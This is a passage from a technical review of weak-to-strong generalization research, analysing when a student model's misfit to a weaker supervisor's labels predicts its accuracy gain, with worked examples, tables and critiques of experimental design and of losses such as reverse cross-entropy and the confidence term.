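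The reply-choosing task of Yao and colleagues has a natural threshold of 0.5. The model scores each reply and turns the difference between the scores into a probability. Swapping the replies turns a probability of 0.7 into 0.3, so only a threshold of 0.5 leads to the same choice in both orders. The yes-or-no tasks of Goel and colleagues also use 0.5, but they lack this symmetry, so a different threshold might change the gain.

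### Datasets where misfit and accuracy rose together

In Mulgund and Pabbaraju's tests with trained heads, the larger students had larger misfits and lower test losses on every dataset. The table shows their accuracy.

| Dataset | Accuracy as the student grows |
|---|---|
| CosmosQA, Amazon Polarity, SciQ | does not fall |
| BoolQ | no claim |
| CIFAR-10, ImageNet | rises |

Accuracy thus moved in the same direction as misfit on five of the six datasets, allowing for ties on the three text datasets. This is weak evidence, because each image dataset has only two students, which would fall in the expected order half the time by chance, and the text datasets all use the same three students. The pattern also covers only the students' order, not the size of their gains, so it doesn't show that a given misfit corresponds to a given number of accuracy points.

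Loss and accuracy also match imperfectly outside weak-to-strong training. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares eight training configurations for a language model with 150 million parameters. Every configuration with augmented training data beat the baseline's average accuracy of 41.0% on five benchmarks, but the configurations ranked differently by validation loss than by accuracy. A difference of 0.05 in loss corresponded to only 1 or 2 points of accuracy, while scores on individual benchmarks varied widely. These benchmarks test different skills from the ones the loss measures, so loss and accuracy should match more closely for a student when both are measured on the same test items.

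### Corrections and new errors in language models

In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) argue that a student corrects its supervisor's mistakes when it cannot fit them without making additional errors. They call this pseudolabel correction. For example, if a supervisor mislabels one of many similar reviews, a student that treats similar reviews alike would have to get the others wrong to reproduce the mistake. By the same reasoning, *p* should be low when the supervisor's mistakes are systematic, because the student can then learn them as easily as the correct labels.

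Goel and colleagues come close to measuring *p*. They paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained each pair on 15 two-class language tasks. The students trained with the confidence term and low-rank adapters, small sets of added weights that modify a network's layers, so their representations were not frozen. Each strong model was also trained on true labels as a reference. The researchers then sorted the test items by whether the supervisor and the reference were each right, and measured the weakly trained student's accuracy in each group.

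The student was right on 71.9% of the items that the supervisor got wrong and the reference got right. Of the items that the supervisor got right and the reference got wrong, the student got 42.2% right and made new errors on the other 57.8%.

To get *p* from these figures, we need the size of each group. Average accuracy was 79.2% for the supervisors, 82.5% for the students and 86.3% for the references. Goel and colleagues also give a combined ceiling of 89.2%. If this ceiling counts the items that either the supervisor or the reference gets right, the groups have the sizes in the table. We calculated the new errors in the bottom row by subtraction, since the total must give the students' accuracy gain of 3.3 points.

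| Group | Share of test items | Corrections | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor wrong, reference right | 10.0% | 7.2% | – |
| Both wrong | 10.8% | about 1.1% | – |
| Supervisor right, reference wrong | 2.9% | – | 1.7% |
| Both right | 76.3% | – | about 3.3% |

The corrections total about 8.3% of the items and the new errors about 5.0%. The disagreement is therefore about 13%, and *p* is about 0.62. An experimenter who used the disagreement to forecast the accuracy gain would have expected 13 points instead of 3.3.

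This estimate is rough because it multiplies averages over different tasks and model pairs, but it doesn't depend much on the meaning of the combined ceiling. The top group must contain at least 7.1% of the items, which is the difference between the references' and the supervisors' accuracy, and *p* would be 0.67 at that minimum. The estimate also covers only supervisors that were more accurate than the untrained student. Goel and colleagues dropped some smaller supervisors whose labels made the student worse than before training. The gains they report average 7.4 points, but they are measured from the student's starting accuracy, so they are not comparable with the 3.3-point gain over the supervisor.

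Part of the disagreement is probably noise. When Goel and colleagues trained the same models on true labels from the other half of the training data, about 10% of the predictions changed. If two such versions of a model are equally accurate, exactly half of their disagreements are corrections. This variation increases disagreement without increasing the gain, and it moves *p* towards 0.5.

The split also depends on whether the student has trained on the items. Among items that the reference got right and the supervisor got wrong, the student was right on 56% in the training half and 71.9% in the test set. It had learned many of the supervisor's mistakes on the training items but did not carry them over to new ones, so *p* has to be estimated from data the student has not trained on. Burns and colleagues also report test agreement separately for items that the supervisor gets right and wrong,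 which gives the same split once the supervisor's accuracy is known.

Which mistakes a student picks up may depend on what it did before training. In *ErrOPD* (2026), a student language model writes its own answers and learns, through reverse KL, to match a teacher's probabilities on them. Qwen3 students that already made the teacher's mistake in at least 0.11% of their samples soon made it at least half as often as the teacher. A student that didn't make the mistake beforehand did not pick it up.

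Training can also correct one error while introducing another. One student often continued lists past their proper end, and its teacher sometimes ended them too early. After training, the student no longer ran past the end but had picked up the teacher's error of stopping early. With a teacher that ended lists in the right place, training corrected the student's original error without adding a new one.

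## What happens when the whole student is fine-tuned

Full fine-tuning removes the limit that a frozen representation places on the student, so most of the projection argument no longer applies. The set of functions the full network can compute is not convex, because the average of two networks' outputs is usually a function that no single network of the same size can compute. The representation also changes in response to the weak labels, so the experimenter does not know in advance which functions the student can reach. If the network is large enough, its best fit to the weak labels is a copy of the supervisor.

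The squared-error identity still applies, but there is no longer a reason to expect the cross term to be near zero. The calculus argument for smooth nonlinear heads doesn't need convexity, but it does need a student that has reached a minimum of the misfit over the whole population. Experimenters usually fine-tune for one or two passes through a few thousand labels, so the argument usually doesn't apply.

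Fully fine-tuned students still have some misfit in practice. Many stop training before they fit all their labels, and even a student that fits every training label can differ from its supervisor on new inputs. Whether the misfit indicates a gain depends on what causes it.

### Four students with the same misfit

In this example, the true values have a mean square of 1, and the supervisor's predictions equal the true values plus an unrelated error with a mean square of 0.4. Each student below has a misfit of 0.20, but for a different reason.

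| Why the student departs from its labels | Student's error | Misfit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its representation makes half of the supervisor's error too hard to learn | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Regularization or early stopping shrinks every answer to 62% of the label | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| It has too few labels, and keeps 86% of the truth and 86% of the error | 0.49 | 0.20 | −0.09 |
| Poor optimization adds random mistakes to a copy of the supervisor | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.20 |

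Misfit predicts the gain only in the top row, where the student leaves out just the supervisor's errors. In the bottom row, the student also picks up those errors, and misfit measures how much accuracy the student loses. Ordinary variation between training runs has the same effect as poor optimization.

The results in the two middle rows depend on the supervisor's error. If it were 0.1 instead of 0.4, shrinking every answer to 62% would give the student an error of 0.18, which is worse than the supervisor's. Real early stopping doesn't shrink every answer equally, because a network learns some patterns sooner than others. Early stopping helps if the student learns the truth before it learns the supervisor's mistakes, as in the two-layer networks of Oliveira and Paquette.

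Burns and colleagues tried several ways to keep a fully fine-tuned student from fitting its weak labels too closely. Heavier penalties on the weights, dropout (which switches off random parts of the network during training) and low-rank adapters gave no significant improvement. Adding random noise to the weak labels made students reproduce the labels less well, especially early in training, but did not make them more accurate by the end. Increasing the misfit was therefore not enough by itself to raise the accuracy gain.

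### A student limited by its number of labels

A shortage of labels can also produce a gain, under narrower conditions. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a September 2026 paper, isolates this cause in linear regression. A supervisor trains on true labels that contain some noise, and a student trains on *m* new inputs the supervisor has labelled. Both use the same features and training rule, and both train to convergence without a weight penalty. The student therefore has no advantage in capacity or from early stopping.

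If *m* is smaller than the number of features *p*, many sets of weights fit the labels exactly, and training selects the one with the smallest norm. These weights lie in the *m*-dimensional span of the inputs, so the student loses any part of the supervisor's weights outside that span. Once *m* reaches *p*, the student recovers the supervisor exactly, so misfit and gain are both zero.

What the student drops may be error or truth. Suppose all features vary equally and the supervisor's error is unrelated to the truth. The student then keeps the same share *k* = *m*/*p* of each, and

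misfit = (1 − *k*) × (supervisor's error + average square of the truth)

gain = (1 − *k*) × (supervisor's error − average square of the truth)

When all features vary equally, the gain is positive only if the supervisor does worse than a model that answers 0 to every input. Nobody would choose such a supervisor, so a useful gain requires features that vary unequally. For example, if the truth depends mostly on the features that vary most, and much of the supervisor's error depends on the others, the student can learn most of the truth from a limited number of labels and avoid much of the error.

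*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism* covers the case where the features' variances decline as a power law. The student beats its supervisor exactly when *m* lies in a range that depends on how fast the variances decline and how much noise there is. A student with too few labels doesn't learn enough of the true function, while one with too many also learns the supervisor's errors. The range can be a single interval, two separate intervals, or every *m* below *p*. As *m* approaches *p*, the misfit shrinks to zero, while the gain may start below zero, become positive and return to zero.

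The analysis also covers students that have more features than their supervisors, where the features are random combinations of the inputs. How much of the supervisor's error reaches the student depends on whether labels or features are scarcer. If labels are scarcer, the student improves only for a bounded range of *m*. If features are scarcer, the student needs more than a certain number of them to improve, and extra labels help. A large language model trained on a few thousand labels resembles the first case more closely, but thresholds from a linear model should not be assumed to hold for a neural network.

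Evidence from language models is similar. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism*, Busbridge and colleagues found in a large 2025 study of distillation (training one model on another's outputs) that adding teacher-labelled examples eventually removed the gain, even when the student was far more capable than the teacher.

### How much the students of 2023 copied

Burns and colleagues used agreement, which is one minus disagreement, to measure how much their fully fine-tuned students copied the supervisor. Agreement was high on language tasks, chess puzzles and reward modeling, and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy.

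If a student agrees with its supervisor more often than the supervisor is right, it must be repeating some of the supervisor's mistakes. Suppose the supervisor is right on 70% of items and the student agrees with it on 80%. Both can be right on at most 70% of items, so the student must repeat the supervisor's mistake on at least 10%, which is at least a third of the supervisor's mistakes.

For a given supervisor, larger students agreed with it less, most clearly on the items that the supervisor got wrong. Burns and colleagues found the same trend when they measured cross-entropy instead of counting matching predictions. This is surprising, because a larger network has more capacity to fit any set of labels. They suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models when labels are limited, and they cite earlier work on distillation in which students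 failed to match their teachers despite having enough capacity.

If that explanation is correct, the misfit of large students comes partly from a representation that resists the supervisor's errors, which is the favourable cause. Early stopping could instead explain the misfit. Burns and colleagues write in the main text that larger students copied less even without early stopping, but in the appendix they describe stopping language runs based on accuracy on held-out weak labels. However, agreement with the supervisor also fell with student size in the chess and reward-modeling runs, which they did not stop early.

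Accuracy did not always rise with disagreement. On chess puzzles with the smallest supervisors, larger students agreed less with their supervisors but were about equally accurate. For a fixed supervisor, flat accuracy means that any extra corrections were offset by an equal number of new errors. The remaining extra disagreements must have been puzzles on which the student and supervisor chose different wrong moves.

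Resistance to a supervisor's errors may also be specific to this set-up. Burns and colleagues expect future models to be very good at predicting what people will say, because they train on large amounts of human text. Such models would easily learn a human supervisor's mistakes, whereas current students have had little reason to learn the mistakes of a small language model.

### Overfitting within one pass through the data

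Students copied their supervisors more as training went on. On reward modeling, students only slightly larger than their supervisors improved steadily. When the student was much larger, accuracy on the true labels often rose and then began to fall well before the student had seen every example once. Memorizing particular examples cannot explain a decline that starts so early. The student was learning a general pattern in the supervisor's mistakes and applying it to new inputs.

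Burns and colleagues estimated how much the student loses by training too long. They compared three stopping points: the end of training, the best accuracy on held-out weak labels, and the best accuracy on the true test labels. The third can't be used in practice because it requires the true labels, which the student is supposed to do without. On the language tasks, stopping there gave a performance gap recovered (PGR) about 15 points higher than the end of training and about 10 points higher than stopping on weak labels. On reward modeling, it gave about 5 points more than the end of training. These differences are slightly too large, because picking the best of several noisy test scores favours scores that are high by chance.

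Stopping training when the student best predicted the supervisor's held-out labels recovered only about a third of the possible improvement on language tasks, because this criterion rewards copied mistakes as much as correct answers.

Some of the student's copying of the supervisor happens in the head. When Burns and colleagues gave fully fine-tuned students a new head trained on true labels, the students became noticeably more accurate, so the original head had not used all the information about the truth in the representation. Realizability can thus improve during full fine-tuning while the student's output moves towards the supervisor's.

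### The confidence loss

The confidence term of the 2023 experiments is a way of limiting this copying. The loss for one item is

(1 − α) × cross-entropy with the weak label + α × cross-entropy with the student's own answer

Burns and colleagues turn the student's probability into an answer of 0 or 1 by setting a threshold so that exactly half of the items in each batch count as "yes", which suits datasets with balanced classes. The weight α rises from 0 to 0.5 over the first 20% of training, or to 0.75 for the largest students.

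The two terms are equivalent to a single cross-entropy with a mixed target. If the weak label gives "yes" a probability of 0.1 and the student's own answer is "yes", the target is 0.1 at the start of training, 0.55 when α is 0.5, and 0.78 when α is 0.75. Once α reaches 0.5, the target for an item is always on the same side of 0.5 as the student's own answer, so the weak label can still make the student less confident, but the target no longer favors the opposite answer. Training on other items can still change the student's answer.

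With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence term raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain training. The term also reduced overfitting. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, early stopping on the true labels instead of the weak ones improved the PGR by 15 percentage points under plain training, but by only about 5 with the confidence term.

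Agreement fell, mainly because students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. In a handful of the most successful cases, it fell below the student's accuracy. With two classes, this means that the student corrected more than half of its supervisor's mistakes, because the two quantities differ only in that agreement counts the mistakes the student copied and accuracy counts the ones it corrected.

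### Averaging over supervisors

Xu and colleagues (ICML 2026) look for a condition that can hold without a fixed or convex class. The cross-entropy version of their inequality appeared in the section on trained heads. The squared-error version is simpler:

expected gain ≥ expected misfit − 2√(student's expected error × *d*)

The expectations average over test inputs and all randomness in training, including which labelled items the supervisor trained on. *d* is the average squared distance between the student and its posterior-mean supervisor, which is the average of all supervisors that could have led to the same student.

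The proof is the same as for cross-entropy, except that predictions replace the supervisors' log-odds. If the student equals the posterior mean, *d* is zero and the expected gain equals the expected misfit, whatever the truth or the kind of network.

For example, suppose half of the possible supervisors give an item 0.7, the other half give it 0.9, and both produce the same student. If the student answers 0.8, its misfit is 0.01 either way. When the truth is 1, the supervisors' squared errors are 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.05, and the student's is 0.04. The average gain is 0.01, equal to the misfit. But the student's error is 0.05 lower than the first group's and 0.03 higher than the second's. The theorem covers the average gain, so the gain in an experiment with one supervisor can fall well short of it.

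### Why training on misfit need not destroy the gain

Xu and colleagues also note the tension between training, which reduces misfit, and the gain, which depends on it. For squared error, they split the expected misfit into two parts:

expected misfit = *d* + *v*

Here *v* is the average squared variation of the supervisors around their posterior mean, which reflects how uncertain the supervisor's identity remains once the student's weights are known. Ideally, training would reduce *d* to zero without changing *v*, because the gain would then equal *v*. However, an experimenter can measure only the sum of *d* and *v*.

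The gain depends heavily on this split. Suppose the misfit is 0.10 and the student's error is 0.20. If *d* is zero, the expected gain is 0.10. If *d* is 0.01, the inequality guarantees a gain of only 0.01. If *d* is the whole misfit, the inequality guarantees only that the gain is above −0.18.

In the last case, the student's weights identify its supervisor exactly. The posterior mean is then that supervisor, and the theorem reduces to the Cauchy–Schwarz bound, which holds for any three functions. The weights of a network that closely fits thousands of soft labels may contain a lot of information about its supervisor. Without the posterior mean, nobody can check how much of a real language model's misfit is *d*.

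### The ridge-regression example

To show that *d* can vanish while the misfit does not, Xu and colleagues analyze ridge regression. The supervisor is a linear function with *p* weights, drawn from a normal distribution with variance *B*. The student passes the input through a layer of fixed random weights and trains only its output weights on *n* weak labels, with a ridge penalty. This is therefore a result for a trained head, not for full fine-tuning. As *n* and *p* grow with *n*/*p* approaching a fraction γ below 1, and the student's layer becomes far wider still, they prove that

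expected misfit → *B*(1 − γ) and *d* → 0

With *B* = 1 and half as many labels as weights, misfit and expected gain both settle at 0.5.

The very wide student behaves like the linear student with too few labels. It keeps the part of the supervisor's weights that the labels determine and treats the rest as zero. The supervisors' weights average close to zero, so zero is also the best guess for the undetermined part, and the student matches the posterior mean.

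That last condition makes the example less encouraging. Xu and colleagues assume that the average of the supervisors' weight vectors keeps a bounded length while the number of weights grows without limit. The predictions of this average supervisor then shrink to zero, while the random variation in each supervisor's predictions stays at *B*, so the weak labels are effectively noise. A model that ignored them and always answered 0 would gain *B*, more than the student does. Every additional label makes the student worse.

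If the average supervisor instead matched the truth and made non-negligible predictions, the formulas for equally varying features would apply, and the gain would be smaller than the misfit or even negative. The example proves that misfit can settle at a positive value for a good reason, but it does not describe a competent supervisor.

The example also predicts that misfit falls as the student grows, apart from a vanishing error. But among the pretrained models of 2023, larger students agreed with their supervisors less, and Mulgund and Pabbaraju's trained heads also had larger misfits on larger networks. Adding random features in the example only makes fitting easier, while a larger pretrained model usually has a better representation as well. Xu and colleagues say a fuller account will probably have to explain how pretraining shapes representations.

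### Tests on GPT-2 and Qwen students

Xu and colleagues tested their ideas on GPT-2 models and on Qwen models of 1.8, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They trained every parameter of the students with early stopping, for one epoch on reward modeling and two epochs on other language tasks.

One experiment approximates the posterior-mean supervisor with an ensemble of five supervisors, each trained on half of a separate set of 10,000 product reviews from Amazon Polarity. Students trained on the average of the supervisors' log-probabilities had a lower test loss than students trained on a single supervisor. Xu and colleagues found the same on a dataset of Twitter messages.

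The ensemble experiment is weaker evidence for the theorem than it may appear. An ensemble usually gives better labels than its members, so its students should improve whatever the relation between misfit and gain. The experiment shows that averaged supervision helps, but not that a student with one supervisor ends up near the posterior mean. Xu and colleagues find that the difference in loss between single-supervisor and ensemble-supervised students shrinks as students get larger. They take this as a sign that larger students approach the posterior mean, but two models can have similar losses without making similar predictions.

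They also split the students' loss into bias, the error of the average prediction over many runs, and variance, the variation between runs. Bias was much larger than variance and accounted for most of the drop in loss as students grew. The posterior-mean mechanism cannot explain this. With two classes, a student that matches the posterior mean has the same average log-odds as its supervisors, and therefore the same bias, so it can only remove variance. Most of the larger students' advantage must come from something else, probably their pretrained knowledge.

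A larger student did not always do better. On Amazon Polarity, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student had a lower loss than the 14-billion one, although both learned from the same 1.8-billion supervisor. Xu and colleagues suggest that a very capable student may reduce its misfit too far and so lose some of the gain. That would be the kind of overfitting to weak labels that Burns and colleagues described, but it is a conjecture, because Xu and colleagues do not compare the two students' misfits. They also do not plot gain against misfit for any of their fully fine-tuned models, so these experiments do not test whether gain approximately equals misfit, as it did in the regression tests with trained heads.

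### Forward and reverse losses

Yao, Yang and colleagues prefer reverse KL for language models because it is what Xu and colleagues describe as mode-seeking. Reverse KL heavily penalises a student for giving probability to an answer that has low probability under the supervisor, so a student that cannot match all the supervisor's probabilities concentrates on the answers to which the supervisor gives high probability.

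This advantage depends on the student fitting the labels imperfectly. If a fully fine-tuned student can match each label separately, doing so minimizes both forward and reverse KL. The choice between them then affects only how training proceeds and which errors remain.

Xu and colleagues studied a different loss, reverse cross-entropy, which is reverse KL plus the entropy of the student's prediction. For a weak label *w* and a student's probability *s*, both for "yes", it is

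−*s* ln *w* − (1 − *s*) ln(1 − *w*)

Reverse cross-entropy is linear in the student's probability *s*, so its minimum is always at 0 or 1. If the weak label is 0.6, forward and reverse KL both pull the student towards 0.6, while reverse cross-entropy pulls it towards 1. A student that reaches 0.99 has a reverse KL misfit of 0.46 on that item but still gives the supervisor's answer. Misfit after this kind of training therefore largely reflects the student's confidence and is little evidence that it has corrected the supervisor's mistakes.

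Reverse cross-entropy is useful when weak labels are uncertain. Xu and colleagues moved every weak label towards 0.5 without changing which class it favoured, so that in the most extreme version a label of 0.9 became 0.5004. As the labels approached 0.5, fully fine-tuned students quickly lost accuracy when trained with ordinary cross-entropy but stayed accurate when trained with reverse cross-entropy. On two reward-modeling datasets, students trained with reverse cross-entropy also lost less accuracy than those trained with either direction of KL.

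The reason is the gradients, which determine how training changes the weights. With ordinary cross-entropy, the gradient vanishes as the student's prediction approaches 0.5. With reverse cross-entropy, it is small but keeps pointing towards the supervisor's class. Xu and colleagues found that gradients under the reverse loss were smaller but more consistent in direction from batch to batch, and that the students' weights moved farther from their starting values.

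When the labels were left unchanged, the losses differed much less. Xu and colleagues fully fine-tuned six student–supervisor pairs on each of two datasets of chatbot replies. In CAI-Harmless, the task is to pick the more harmless reply, while HH-RLHF here tests preferences about harmlessness or helpfulness. The table shows the average change in accuracy relative to ordinary cross-entropy, in percentage points, and the number of pairs that improved.

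| Loss | CAI-Harmless | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse cross-entropy | −0.30 (1 of 6) | +0.68 (6 of 6) |
| Confidence loss of Burns and colleagues | −0.08 (1 of 6) | +0.60 (6 of 6) |
| Reverse for the least confident labels, ordinary for the rest | +0.32 (6 of 6) | +1.02 (6 of 6) |
| Weighted sum of both | +0.08 (4 of 6) | +1.29 (6 of 6) |

Students reach 93% to 97% accuracy on CAI-Harmless but only 66% to 71% on HH-RLHF. Reverse cross-entropy and the confidence loss help on HH-RLHF and slightly hurt on CAI-Harmless. This is consistent with the idea that a student benefits from following its labels less closely when they are often wrong.

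The comparison favours the three lower rows because each of their figures is the best result from four to six settings, while plain cross-entropy had no such settings. Many of the differences are also small for a test set of 4,000 items, where accuracy near 67% has a standard error of about 0.7 points.

On HH-RLHF, the two 14-billion-parameter Qwen students improved the most, by 1.2 to 3.2 points depending on the loss. Under ordinary cross-entropy, the one with the 1.8-billion-parameter supervisor had reached only 66.0%, compared with 68.5% for the 7-billion-parameter student of the same supervisor. The larger student therefore had the smaller accuracy gain until a different loss made up the difference.

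## Comparing the relation across tasks and model pairs

The published plots of gain against misfit look alike, but their points represent different things. In some plots, each point is a task, with the student and supervisor fixed. This helps someone who already has both models predict on which tasks the student will improve most. In other plots, only the supervisor changes, which helps someone choose whose labels to train on. If only the student changes, the plot helps someone choose which model to train.

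The table groups the earlier experiments by what they varied. A point is on the line if gain equals misfit and below it if gain is smaller.

| Experiment | What differs between points | Position of the points |
|---|---|---|
| Charikar and colleagues, synthetic regression | task | on the line |
| The same, with roles reversed or little pretraining data | task | far below, with negative gains |
| Charikar and colleagues, essays | supervisor | below |
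| Charikar and colleagues, French reviews | supervisor | rising, probably near the line |
| Charikar and colleagues, molecules | supervisor and data split | below in all 24 averages |
| Yao and colleagues, synthetic regression | task | around the line |
| Mulgund and Pabbaraju, synthetic classification | task | on the line, with more scatter at 100 classes |
| Mulgund and Pabbaraju, text and images | student | below |
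| The same, with the best student in place of the truth | student and dataset | close to the line |

The experiments that treated each task as a data point all used synthetic data, while those that varied the supervisor or the student all used real data. Either the data or the experimental design could therefore explain the close match on synthetic tasks and the shortfall on real ones. Under the theory, the data is the more likely cause, because real tasks are rarely realizable. An experiment with one pair of pretrained models and many real tasks would separate the two explanations, but the table contains no such experiment.

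### The built-in correlation

Under squared error, gain and misfit both contain the supervisor's error. The squared-error identity can be rearranged as

misfit = supervisor's error + student's error − 2 × overlap

where the overlap is the average product of the two models' mistakes. A worse supervisor raises both quantities, so they tend to rise together even if the misfit reveals nothing about the student.

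The effect is clearest when the two models' mistakes are unrelated and the overlap is zero. The misfit is then the sum of the two errors, and the gain is the supervisor's error minus the student's. Suppose four supervisors of different quality each have a student with an error of 0.1.

| Supervisor's error | Misfit | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
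| 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

These points lie exactly on a line with a slope of 1, 0.2 below the line of equality. The correlation is 1, but the misfit adds no information here because the gain is the supervisor's error minus 0.1. Four models trained on true labels, with unrelated errors of 0.1, would produce the same plot. A reader could easily overlook the shortfall of 0.2 on axes that run to 2.

With perfect students, the points would fall on the line of equality for the same trivial reason.

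Suppose next that the student's error also varies from point to point, independently of the supervisor's. Write *V* for the variance of the supervisors' errors across the points and *U* for the variance of the students' errors. Gain and misfit then both have variance *V* + *U*, and their covariance is *V* − *U*, so their correlation is

(*V* − *U*) / (*V* + *U*)

If the supervisors' errors have three times the standard deviation of the students' errors, the correlation is (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8. Researchers who pair one student with supervisors of very different sizes, as in the molecular tests, can therefore expect a high correlation before running the experiment.

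When the supervisor is fixed, *V* is zero and the formula instead gives a correlation of −1, since a less accurate student has a larger misfit and a smaller gain. Mulgund and Pabbaraju fixed the supervisor in experiments on text and images and found that misfit and gain rose together. They used cross-entropy rather than squared error, but the supervisor's loss was still constant within each comparison, so it cannot have produced the trend. For squared error, misfit can rise while the student's error falls only if the overlap shrinks by more than half as much as that error, which means the better students must share fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. The ordering of their students is therefore better evidence for the theory than a much higher correlation across supervisors would be, although each dataset has only two or three students.

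Scale has the same effect when each point is a task. Doubling all the weights of a synthetic regression task doubles the ground-truth function, the fitted heads and their errors, so gain and misfit both grow fourfold. Tasks that differ only in scale therefore lie along a ray from the origin. This explains why gain and misfit correlate across such tasks, but not why the slope of the ray is 1.

### What a fair test would report

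Dividing by the supervisor's error removes the shared term. Let *e* be the student's error and *o* the overlap, both as fractions of the supervisor's error. Then

relative gain = 1 − *e*

relative misfit = 1 + *e* − 2*o*

relative gain − relative misfit = −2(*e* − *o*)

The difference is zero when the student inherited all its mistakes from the supervisor, because *o* then equals *e*. When they share no mistakes, *o* is zero and the difference is −2*e*. For the four supervisors in the example, the relative misfits are 1.5, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.05, and the relative gains are 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. Relative gain therefore falls linearly as relative misfit rises, whereas absolute gain rose linearly with absolute misfit.

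Relative misfit is also at most 1 whenever gain is at least misfit, because gain can never exceed the supervisor's error. For four of the eight ESOL supervisors, relative misfit exceeded 1 on average, which a plot in relative units would have made obvious.

Relative units work badly when the supervisor is almost perfect, as in the experiments with reversed roles, because the denominator is then close to zero. In these cases the supervisor's error alone is enough to predict a small gain, since a near-zero error leaves almost no room for improvement, however large the misfit.

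A fair test also needs a baseline forecast of the gain from the supervisor's error alone. Misfit is useful to the extent that it improves this forecast. It brings no improvement in the example with unrelated mistakes, but *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives an example of the opposite. In that example, each model has one useful feature and many noisy ones. The student's useful feature is the truth, while the supervisor's is the truth mixed with noise. If η is the share of truth in the supervisor's useful feature, then with enough labels the supervisor's error is 1 − η and the student's is (1 − η)². The student reproduces the supervisor's underestimate of the truth but drops the noise. The misfit on new inputs and the gain both equal η(1 − η).

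| Supervisor's error | Student's error | Misfit | Gain | Relative misfit and gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.2 |

Across these four supervisors, the supervisor's error is uncorrelated with the gain, while the misfit predicts the gain exactly. Misfit here means misfit on new inputs, because the student uses its noisy features to fit the training labels almost perfectly.

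How to measure uncertainty depends on the question the plot is meant to answer. The synthetic tests used 100 tasks but only one pair of models, so they are weak evidence about other pairs. To estimate how well the relation holds for other pairs, an experimenter has to repeat the whole procedure, including pretraining any representations made for the experiment, drawing the supervisor's training sample and splitting the data. The error bars should then come from resampling whole pairs or whole tasks rather than single points. The inequality of Xu and colleagues covers only the average gain over many supervisors, which is another reason to train several of each size.

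### Why losses from different tasks do not mix

On regression tasks, gain and misfit are measured in squared error, so they carry the square of the label's units. Converting the FreeSolv labels from kilocalories to kilojoules, a factor of 4.184, would multiply every gain and misfit by 17.5 without changing any model. The tests already have very different scales. Misfit extends to 0.40 or less in Charikar and colleagues' essay plots, to 70 on the French reviews and to 200 on FreeSolv. In a single plot of all three, the essay points would all fall near the origin, and the correlation would depend almost entirely on the other two datasets.

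Pooling results across tasks can reverse a trend. Suppose two supervisors produce misfits of 0.2 and 0.3 with gains of 0.15 and 0.10 on one task, and misfits of 2 and 3 with gains of 1.5 and 1.0 on another task measured on a scale ten times larger. The larger misfit goes with the smaller gain within each task, but the correlation over all four points is +0.82. A report therefore has to give the results within each task beside any pooled figure.

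The scale of cross-entropy changes between tasks. A model that spreads its probability evenly has a loss of 0.69 with two classes and 6.9 with 1,000. Mulgund and Pabbaraju left ImageNet out of one combined plot of the difference between misfit and gain against the number of heads because its values were so far off the scale of the others.

Dividing the misfit by the supervisor's loss helps less with cross-entropy than in regression, because part of that loss may be the entropy of the true labels. Suppose a supervisor's cross-entropy is 0.60, of which 0.40 is unavoidable, and the misfit is 0.10. The relative misfit is 0.17 when divided by the whole loss and 0.50 when divided by the avoidable 0.20. On ordinary labelled data, the avoidable part is unknown. The ratio of gain to misfit avoids this problem because the entropy cancels out of the gain, but it is unstable when the misfit is small.

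Mulgund and Pabbaraju's plot that uses the best student as the reference, instead of the truth, does pool text and image datasets. The supervisor's error against that reference differs between datasets, so the built-in correlation returns and the spread of the points along the line is uninformative.

### The missing preference data

Mulgund and Pabbaraju left out Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a chat-preference dataset, because earlier results on it were noisy. It is one of the five text datasets in the code that OpenAI released for the 2023 experiments.

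Their reason is understandable, but Xu and colleagues' fully fine-tuned students did clearly better than guessing on a subset of the dataset, so it isn't hopeless. Heads trained on frozen GPT-2 representations might do much worse.

It is hard to say which way the omission biases the evidence. Suppose people are evenly split on every pair of replies, so that the true probability is always 0.5, and the supervisor has learned noise and predicts 0.2 or 0.8. A student that always predicts 0.5 has a misfit and a loss gain of 0.22 each, so its point lies exactly on the line, although no model can exceed 50% accuracy on this task. If the supervisor has instead found a real pattern in the preferences that the student's head cannot express, the point lies below the line.

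The omission limits the claim. The real-data evidence on classification comes from question answering, product reviews and photographs, where models do fairly well. It doesn't cover preference labels, which developers use to train reward models and on which Burns and colleagues found plain weak-to-strong training least effective. Goel and colleagues similarly dropped HellaSwag, a dataset of sentence completions, because their weak and strong models often scored below 60% on it. Both papers report their omissions openly, and in each case the omitted task is one on which the models perform badly.

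### How far a fitted relation carries over

Charikar and colleagues' essay experiment is a small test of whether the relation carries over between tasks, since all six rubrics share the same student, supervisors, essays and scoring scale. Judging by the ends of the plot axes, the ratio of gain to misfit still runs from about 0.5 for vocabulary and conventions to 0.7 for grammar. A ratio fitted on grammar would overestimate the gain on conventions by about 40%. The differences are larger in the molecular tests, where the same student and eight supervisor designs came close to the ideal case on Lipop but not on ESOL.

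Goel and colleagues' experiment is much broader, with 180 training runs across 15 tasks, but they do not plot misfit. They measure the similarity of the supervisor and the student before weak-to-strong training, when the student has only a trained classification head. Their measure, called CAPA, compares the models' agreement with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

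similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

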